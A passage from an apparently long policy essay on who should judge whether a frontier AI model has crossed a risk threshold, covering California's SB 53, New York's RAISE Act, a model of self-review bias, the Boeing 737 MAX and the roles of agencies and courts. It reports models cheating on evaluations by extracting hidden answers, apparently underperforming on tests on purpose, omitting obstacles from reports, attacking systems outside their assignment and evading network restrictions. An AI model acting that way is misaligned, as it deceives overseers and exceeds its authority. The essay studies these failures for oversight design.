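Each company is therefore the trigger authority, the review authority and the consequence authority for its own models. The companies differ in how many insiders must agree and how much outsiders can find out afterwards. OpenAI's board has an express power to reverse a decision, which is a real check on the chief executive. But the directors are responsible for the same organisation, and outsiders have no formal role in certifying a model or revising a threshold.

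### What California fixes and what it leaves to the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force on 1 January 2026, turns part of this voluntary arrangement into law.

The legislature itself decided which companies to cover by setting compute and revenue thresholds, neither of which depends on how dangerous a model is. Later fine-tuning counts towards the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer is "large", and has the heaviest duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

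The law also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

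The legislature did not specify how capable a model has to be before it poses such a risk. Instead, each large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its own thresholds, and must keep to it. The developer chooses which abilities to test, which tests to use and what scores count as crossing a threshold, and then tests its own model.

OpenAI responded with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is the foundation for its approach and the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while the governance framework uses California's much lower figures.

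Its top two tiers for cyberattack and for biological and chemical weapons nevertheless closely follow the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. A description that OpenAI wrote for its own voluntary policy is therefore now part of a document that California law requires it to follow.

OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control also comes close to a definition of superintelligence. A model reaches it if it is "superior to the most expert humans" at most complex projects, can operate on its own for extended periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, combines the same three elements, but OpenAI's comparison with humans is much stricter because matching people is not enough. Except for the tiers on self-improvement, OpenAI calls its tiers exploratory and expects that they may change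 substantially. Even so, OpenAI is already writing the kind of thresholds that Congress is struggling to define, and judging its own models against them.

### What the state can punish

California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a figure that TensorFeed also gives in its summary of the law. A large developer is liable if it does any of the following:

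- It fails to publish or submit a required document, such as its framework or the report that must accompany a new model.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is exempt.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident.
- It fails to comply with its own framework.

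If a developer honestly follows its published procedure but wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe, the mistake itself does not violate this law. The developer could still face an ordinary lawsuit over any resulting harm.

The duty to comply with the framework lets the state challenge some bad decisions, depending on how precisely the developer has written the framework. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards whenever a model scores at least 80% on a test of weapons knowledge. If a model scores 85% and the company releases it without the safeguards, the attorney general can check the score against the promise. If the company had promised only to consider the score as part of a holistic judgement, it could weigh the same 85% against other evidence and decide that the model had not crossed the threshold. The attorney general would then have to show that the company skipped a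 step or misdescribed what it did.

OpenAI uses the second kind of wording in its California framework. It has a scientific reason to do so, since some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model has one. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It describes this cautious approach as an example of past practice, not as a rule for every case.

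The law makes concealment riskier. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use of its models. The law protects certain employees who report dangers or violations, so a company that hides a test result risks being reported by the people who ran the test.

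### Who can move the lines

Only California's legislature can change the definitions in SB 53, including the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

A developer can revise its own risk thresholds much faster, and without anyone's approval. It must review its framework at least once a year and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company could therefore raise a threshold and explain the change to the public up to a month later, as long as it doesn't misrepresent what it has done.

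| Question | The coverage lines | The risk thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote them? | The legislature | The developer |
| Who has an interest in the verdict? | Developers close to the compute or revenue line | The developer that wants to release the model |
| Who certifies that a case meets them? | The developer at first, from its records | The developer, from its assessments |
| Who can verify this or hear an appeal? | The attorney general, and a court if the developer disputes coverage | The attorney general and courts, but only on honesty and compliance with the framework |
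| Who may revise them? | The legislature | The developer, with a published justification |

The answers in this table also broadly apply to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but the answer on appeals would have been different under the Act's first version. That version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have examined whether the risk was unreasonable, even if the developer had followed its own procedure and described it truthfully.

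Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, which passed them in March 2026. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the text, including the compute and revenue thresholds, close to California's. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. A developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish annual reports. It will give New York more expertise than an attorney general working alone, but the developer still decides whether its model has crossed its risk threshold.

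OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that these two laws and Illinois's SB 315, which adds outside audits, share requirements that Congress should adopt nationally. OpenAI is an interested party because it has to comply with all three. Its description of the laws as sharing requirements fits New York's final text much better than the earlier version, which would have banned unreasonably risky releases.

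### How other jurisdictions assign the work

Governments outside the United States also commonly give the assessment to the developer, although they assign more of it to themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries and territories that matter to AI policy but host no frontier developer. It codes laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026, treating each relevant section of a document as one provision.

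Of the provisions on assessing systemic risk, 46% place the duty on a public authority, and nearly as many place it on the provider, the company that supplies the model. Only three place it on deployers, the organisations that use the model, and three on bodies in a particular sector. The UK accounts for a third of the provisions that assign the duty to an authority, and five other jurisdictions count as authority-led because of a single provision each. In the jurisdictions that have legislated in any depth (the EU, South Korea, Kenya and Japan), the duty falls mainly on the provider.

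The authorities also have no provisions specifically tied to the period before release, when a developer applies its thresholds. Many of their provisions set up risk registers or give an official body a general duty to monitor AI, but this kind of oversight doesn't certify whether a particular model is safe to deploy.

Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two. By another count, the duty falls on a deployer in 43 provisions, a provider in 40 and a national authority in 30. Independent checks usually come from existing systems, such as bank supervision and data protection, and take place when an organisation seeks certification. They are less common while a developer is building a model.

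These figures measure how often documents assign a task, and a strategy paper counts as much as a statute. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and only two of those require anything of the model's developer, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions to cover a wide range, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole.

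Schwab and colleagues find that the great majority of provisions on safety testing leave the threshold, the benchmark and the conditions for failure unspecified. The assessor must then set them, and under most provisions on testing the assessor is the organisation being assessed. That organisation may also keep the result to itself, because fewer than a quarter of the provisions on systemic risk require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority.

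## Does self-review bias the decision?

A developer that judges its own model has a conflict of interest because it loses sales if it restricts a safe model, while other people suffer most of the harm if it clears a dangerous one. This difference could bias the developer toward clearing the model.

### How likely must danger be before a restriction is worthwhile?

Suppose an official has to decide whether to restrict a model that has probability p of having crossed a danger threshold. If she restricts a model that is below the threshold, society loses F, the value of the delayed product. If she clears a model that is above it, society suffers harm M.

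Restricting the model is a mistake only if it is below the threshold, so the expected loss from restricting it is (1 − p) × F. The expected loss from clearing it is p × M. She should restrict the model when p × M is larger, which happens when p is greater than F/(F + M).

If a wrong restriction does 1 unit of damage (F) and a wrong clearance does 19 (M), the decision-maker should restrict the model whenever the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 1/20, or 5%, even if it is probably safe.

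Now suppose the developer makes the decision. It bears all of F but only 1 of the 19 units of harm, and other people bear the rest. Its own cut-off is therefore 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If p is 20%, society's expected loss is 3.8 if the model is cleared and 0.8 if it is restricted. The developer's own expected loss is 0.2 if it clears the model and 0.8 if it restricts it, so it releases the model.

The developer and the official can reach different decisions without any dishonesty. They can agree on the evidence and on the 20%, and the developer can publish both. Their decisions differ because they are weighing different losses.

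Liability narrows the gap by making the developer pay for more of the harm:

| Harm the developer bears, out of 19 | Probability at which it restricts the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |

The last row is hard to reach in practice. Victims have to prove that the model caused their losses, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation adds little for a company in which Amazon planned to invest $50 billion. Reputation can also narrow the gap, but only if the public finds out that the model was involved. If outsiders would trace a disaster back to the model only half the time, the developer's expected loss of reputation is half what it would be if they always did.

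Competition widens the gap between the developer's interests and society's. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic after OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026. OpenAI loses a customer when someone switches, but society loses little because that person still gets an AI model. If the fear of losing customers made the developer count a wrong restriction as a loss of 3 instead of 1, it would wait until danger was 75% likely before restricting the model.

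OpenAI has asked for help with this problem. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes the company's proposal for capability thresholds that apply to every developer, so that careful ones don't fall behind. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Shared thresholds would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, but here too a developer is suggesting the measure by which others would judge it.

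These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured F or M for a frontier model. The developer doesn't bear all of F, since a wrong restriction hurts users too. If the developer bore half of F and 1 of the 19 units of harm, its cut-off would be 33%, still far above 5%.

A developer can also profit from talk of AI's dangers. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the companies' safety views are sincere but that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Strict rules could burden those rivals more, which gives a large developer a reason to support regulation but a much weaker reason to find its own new product too dangerous to sell. Jackson expected sceptics to call OpenAI's decision a publicity stunt, and replied that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety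 problems.

### Where judgement enters an evaluation

The formula takes p as given, but self-interest can also distort the estimate of p. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the same file on a road accident and asked them to predict what a judge would award. Those playing the injured person predicted much higher awards than those playing the defendant, even though accurate predictions earned them money. The difference shrank when participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file, which suggests that those who knew their side beforehand had unintentionally read the evidence in their own favour.

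Evaluators of AI models have more freedom than those participants because they also produce the evidence. They begin by choosing the tests, and two reasonable tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, then placed both models in simulations where they could attack software projects outside their assignment. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

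Both results may be accurate, since Astra could behave better in one situation and worse in another. Jackson adds that Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, although AISI's Robert Kirk said it also attacked targets it had described as real. Even so, a developer that ran only the first test could sincerely have felt reassured.

Evaluators can also discount a result they have already obtained. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than Sol. A developer hoping for a low rating could have dismissed the perfect score for the same reason and not run a second test.

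The developer must next choose how hard to work at drawing out a model's abilities. METR lists full elicitation among the common commitments in company policies, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort in testing. For example, the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on OpenAI's high-level biology tests, while the outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. This is only one blogger's inference, but a developer satisfied with a low score has little reason to investigate it.

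A developer that controls when it confirms a finding and when it approves its safeguards could also delay an awkward finding until the safeguards are ready. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack. On 1 September, it confirmed the finding and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's early warning counts against a deliberate delay here, since the warning came the day after staff reached their conclusion and halted some work on Astra.

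Finally, somebody has to interpret the threshold. A model can reach Critical by developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the framework doesn't specify how many. The attacks OpenAI described in detail were against a browser and an operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical classification could have insisted on more systems, so OpenAI seems to have read its own wording strictly.

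In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. This is a practical way to classify a huge amount of work. But if Claude tends to overstate its part in a project, the same error could affect thousands of ratings, and adding more ratings would not remove it. It is also unclear whether a high figure benefits Anthropic, since it might impress investors but bring the company closer to a threshold for automated research. Outside researchers could check the figure by rating a random sample of the projects without seeing Claude's answers.

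### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

How testers treat ambiguous runs can matter more than any of these choices. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks. The set has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR uses them to measure a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

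Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the task's rules instead of solving the problem. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
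|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the reliable range |

If a law had set its threshold at 40 hours, an ordinary working week, Sol would have been below it under the usual method and above it under the other two.

Each method is defensible. An employer who wants to know whether Sol can do a programmer's job should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about a model breaking out of its restrictions might count it as evidence of ability, because finding a hidden answer takes skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, though it looks neutral. A developer that wanted a low number could count cheating as failure and defend that choice in good faith, especially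 since it is METR's standard method.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside assessment therefore depended partly on evidence from the developer.

OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions or tone, and that both sides informally understood the review to be about confidentiality. Even so, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

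### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided in 2026

OpenAI made several decisions against its immediate commercial interest. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new caution to early evidence about Astra and to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. It then rated Astra as Critical, a rating it had never given a model before, and restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities.

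Later evidence supports the rating. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately including a way in. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 full attempts, and Sol never succeeded. AISI ran the test without the models' public safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a technical error gave the models extra access at the start. Under these conditions, the result doesn't show that Astra could break into any given company, but it makes it hard to argue that OpenAI exaggerated.

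In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, when a new flagship model would have been especially useful. It had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got around its network restrictions on 20 September. That halt lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*).

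It is hard to tell what standard Jain applied. GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that the Wall Street Journal's report did not name them. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the faults Jain had described in GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a large improvement on the cancelled GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the evaluations or the required scores.

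OpenAI was open about a different threshold, AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating, and that OpenAI rated the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level.

Other decisions fit the worry about self-interest better. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the formula, competition raised the cost of a restriction.

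Anthropic could answer that competition also reduces what a restriction achieves. If a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, pausing alone would prevent only part of M, and even an impartial official would need stronger evidence before ordering one company to stop. The argument is serious, but every developer in a close race can make it. Anthropic has still slowed down in particular cases. It told Axios in November that it had delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen its safety measures, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

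OpenAI also appears to have taken weeks to tell Australian officials about a Medicare portal breach in which its agents accessed government medical data. Jackson treats this as a reason not to trust the company blindly. The delay concerns disclosure rather than a threshold finding, but late reporting deprives outsiders of evidence they could use to question a company's findings.

### Why these cases cannot measure bias

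Clear cases reveal little about bias, so the fact that OpenAI has made more strict decisions than lenient ones is only weak evidence that it is trustworthy. By September the evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level was so strong that a decision-maker would have restricted it whether their cut-off was a 5% or a 50% probability of danger. The two cut-offs lead to different decisions only when the probability lies between them, and companies seldom publish their reasoning in such cases or state a probability at all. The August announcement is more informative because OpenAI tightened its controls while it was still unsure.

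The public record is also incomplete, and the gaps could mislead in either direction. Companies usually announce when they cancel a flagship model, and journalists report breaches. But nobody reports a model that its developer wrongly cleared if it did no harm, and a wrongly restricted model may never reach anyone who could show that it was safe.

To measure this bias, researchers would need to give the same evidence to the developer and to independent judges who don't know the developer's verdict, and repeat this for many borderline models. Suppose an unbiased developer would be stricter than the judges half the time and more lenient the other half. The probability that it would be more lenient in three cases out of three is one in eight. For ten out of ten, the probability is about one in a thousand, so luck would be a poor explanation for that result. No such set of cases exists for AI,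 so the best evidence on how self-review can fail comes from another industry.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new airliner design. The FAA has long delegated parts of this work to private engineers because it lacks the staff to inspect everything. From 2009, Boeing had an Organization Designation Authorization, which let a unit of its own employees do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervised the unit, but Boeing appointed and paid its members.

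The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated it was too high. Faulty readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. The majority blamed pressure to keep costs down and stay on schedule, faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA. It also found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had a conflict of interest.

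The report describes choices much like those an AI evaluator could make. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed.

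Boeing also had money at stake. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required Southwest's pilots to train in a simulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who represented the FAA reported undue pressure.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and those employees can speak to FAA staff directly. The Act penalises managers who interfere with them and manufacturers that withhold safety-critical information. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about human reactions before delegating decisions on critical design features.

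Much of the Boeing case applies to AI. Like the staff who evaluate a frontier model, Boeing's representatives worked for the company whose product they reviewed, faced its deadlines and had some room for interpretation. But a regulator with detailed safety standards and the power to ground the aircraft supervised them. AI developers in the United States have no equivalent supervisor, so in this respect the comparison probably understates the problem.

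It is less convincing in other respects. The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so it had a strong financial reason to avoid them. The difference between private and public costs therefore explains only part of the failure. Boeing's staff seem mainly to have underestimated the danger. Greater liability might not have corrected that mistake, but an outsider who saw the simulator result might have.

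Critics of self-review also choose this case because it ended in disaster. The FAA delegated work on many other aircraft during years when flying on US airlines was extremely safe. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound. The 737 MAX shows how self-review can fail even under supervision, but we can't estimate the failure rate from one case.

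### The defence of self-review

One argument for self-review is that developers' staff can examine training records, internal incidents and every version of a model. METR partly agrees. It worries that future models may learn to misbehave without being caught, and says that checking for this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release evaluations don't provide. But a developer can choose to share access with outsiders. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a version without safeguards, and the embedded assessors it announced in November may see more.

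Expertise is a weaker argument for self-review than it once was. Developers probably know best how to draw out their models' abilities, but outside testers have also found important problems. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's external filters switched off, and found that it rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. After the group reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with the full public safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

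Speed is a better reason to leave some decisions with the developer. In August OpenAI went from an internal conclusion to a public warning and new restrictions within about a day. IT之家 reports that the company has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agency that had to hold a hearing first would be dangerously slow. But speed only justifies letting a developer restrict its own model without permission. Releasing a model is rarely so urgent, and SecureBio needed only 18 days from first access to its final report. Since the financial conflict mostly pushes developers towards release, outside review could focus on decisions to clear a model and leave developers free to stop at any time.

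Developers also have good reasons to keep some details secret. A full report on Astra's hacking tests could describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and rivals would like to see OpenAI's training methods. METR accepts that developers may reasonably check reports for confidential details. But developers could also use a right to remove secrets to remove criticism. A contract could let the developer delete technical details but guarantee that the reviewer may publish its verdict. Such a contract would have dealt with METR's main reservation about its own evaluation.

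The last argument for self-review is liability. If a court will hold the developer responsible for a disaster, the developer arguably ought to make the decision. With official approval, the developer could even be less careful, because it could later tell a jury that the government had cleared the model. Legislators can prevent this by specifying that approval is no defence in a lawsuit. But liability can discourage thorough self-review, because a written finding that a model is dangerous would be valuable evidence for anyone who later sued. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer that staff don't look too closely or don't write down what they find.

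## Should an agency, a legislature or a court decide?

If a developer should not make the final decision on whether its own model has crossed the threshold, a public body could. Agencies, legislatures and courts already settle technical questions about medicines, aircraft and banks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016), compares the three as regulators of AI and proposes a different role for each.

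He wanted legislators to set the goals, because how much risk the public should accept is a question of values, and voters can remove legislators who answer it badly. An agency would write the detailed rules, since it can hire specialists, investigate for itself and act before anyone is hurt. Courts would decide who pays after an AI system causes harm. The agency would also certify AI systems. A company would have limited liability for a certified system but would pay for any harm an uncertified one caused, however careful the company had been.

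Scherer doubted that the agency would always have enough expertise. When a technology is new, the only people able to judge its risks may be those building it, and companies can pay them more than a government can. The leading methods in AI had also changed repeatedly over six decades, so specialists in one generation of systems might struggle to assess the next.

Some of this has turned out better than he feared. He expected large, visible companies to make the most important advances, and they have, so a regulator knows whom to watch. Governments have also found capable testers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, caught GPT-6 Astra attacking software outside its assignment, which OpenAI's own test had not revealed. But the US Supreme Court has made it harder for an agency to interpret a vague word, and presidents have gained more control over agencies that Congress meant to be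 independent.

| | Agency | Legislature | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can employ full-time testers, if it can compete for them | Relies on hearings, staff and lobbyists | Relies mostly on experts hired by the two sides |
| Speed | Can act on one model quickly if the law allows; a new rule often takes years | Months or years for each change, if it happens at all | Can issue an urgent order; a full case often takes years |
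| Access to secrets | Can inspect models and hold classified material | A few committees can see them, but most members can't | A judge can read them in private, but fairness limits what she can hide from either side |
| Independence from developers | Staff may want jobs in the industry | Members need campaign money | Strong, though a rich company can pay for more experts |
| Independence from politicians | Depends on who can dismiss its head | None | Strong for federal judges, who serve for life |
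| Accountability | To Congress, the president and the courts | To voters | Through appeals and published reasons |

An agency is the best placed of the three to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, because it can test the model before anyone is harmed and keep what it learns secret. Its weakness is that it may not stay independent of politicians. Scherer's examples of protected officials included the governors of the Federal Reserve, whom a president can remove only for cause. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving such a cause, and the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case. A drafter therefore can't rely on a for-cause removal clause to keep a new AI agency independent.

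### The agency in the Sanders–Casar plan

The summary of Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence proposes a cabinet-level agency. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to override a shutdown command, and supervise the removal of any it found. A board of AI experts would give the agency independent scientific and technical advice.

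Cabinet rank would give the agency influence within the government, but a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time. The board might restrain a secretary who wanted to please the president, but the summary doesn't specify who would appoint its members, whether their advice would be public, or whether the secretary would have to explain rejecting it.

It also doesn't specify who decides that a system is superintelligent. The agency presumably would, since it would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any such system. But before a judge could send an engineer to prison, a jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the system met the definition. The agency could therefore destroy a system, and a jury could later acquit its makers because it wasn't convinced that the system was superintelligent. Congress could avoid this by ordering the agency to keep the system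 locked away until the trial was over, despite the risk that someone might steal it.

The agency's readiness would also be a legal trigger, because the bill would pause advanced development until the agency was running and had clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Companies usually benefit when a regulator is slow to write rules, but here delay would keep them from training new models. A president could prolong the pause by leaving the agency understaffed, or avoid it by declaring the agency ready with very weak rules.

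*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the plan is now before Congress as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, both in committee. The Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections, so a reintroduced bill would have a better chance in 2027. President Trump could still veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### What can an agency do with a word like AGI?

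Suppose Congress tells an agency to regulate AGI but does not define the term. From 1984 to 2024, courts would probably have let the agency choose among researchers' definitions, because under the *Chevron* doctrine they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's view they find persuasive, but they no longer have to accept it just because it is reasonable. If the agency adopted Hendrycks's test of ten mental abilities and a developer sued, a judge with no training in AI could decide that AGI means something else.

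*Loper Bright* leaves Congress two ways to use an agency's expertise. Congress can set a score on a particular test and have the agency determine whether a model has reached it. Courts still defer to agencies on many questions of fact, so a judge would be slow to overturn that finding. Congress can also expressly give the agency the power to define a term. A court would be much more likely to uphold the agency's definition if the statute said "AGI, as the Secretary defines it by regulation" than if it said only "AGI", although the court would still check that the definition stayed within the limits Congress had set.

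The major questions doctrine limits how far an agency can stretch an existing law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, illustrate it with *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Everyone in that case agreed that the Environmental Protection Agency could set standards for power plants, but the agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to push coal plants to produce less or to subsidise gas, wind or solar power. The Court held that Congress had not clearly authorised such a large step. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could require developers to get approval for AI models without a new statute. Even under a new statute, an agency that used a loose definition of AGI to halt most frontier development would face the same challenge.

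Rulemaking procedure adds to the delay. Besides taking public comments, a federal agency often has to analyse a rule's costs and benefits and get approval from a White House office before issuing it. The president's staff can therefore hold up a new definition of AGI without firing anyone. An agency can usually act faster when it applies an existing definition to one company's model. A sensible statute would require the agency to write the definition before the first difficult case arrives, and then let it rule on each model by order.

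### Would a licence to release a model violate free speech?

An agency that must approve a model before release may also face a First Amendment challenge. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or the output of a language model is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its trained parameters. They still advise legislators to plan for strong protection.

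They expect a licensing system to survive if it has four safeguards: clear standards for approval, a prompt decision, a right to go to court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A court might not require these safeguards if it found that the system did not target what the model expressed. A law that merely forbade releasing AGI without permission would lack clear standards, because officials could approve one company's model and refuse a rival's by changing what they meant by AGI.

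The burden of justification is harder to reconcile with the approval system that Mark and Scher propose, in which developers would have to show in advance that their models are safe, much as drug companies do with new drugs. If the agency refused a licence and the developer sued, the government might have to prove that the refusal was justified. When the evidence is unclear, the result could depend entirely on which side has the burden of proof.

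If a court found that a rule targeted particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher suggest using OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as templates because these already identify specific dangers. This would make the rule easier to defend, but it would also write the companies' own thresholds into federal law.

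The government may be able to show a compelling interest before a disaster happens. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully, although the government had not proved that any attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think that help with biological weapons fits this precedent well, but that some judges may find losing control of an AI too abstract. The danger behind an AGI threshold would also be relatively abstract, because general ability isn't itself dangerous.

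They are much less hopeful about classifying AI research as secret, because the government would probably have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm, as it must to stop a newspaper from printing a story.

### What happens if Congress must approve each definition?

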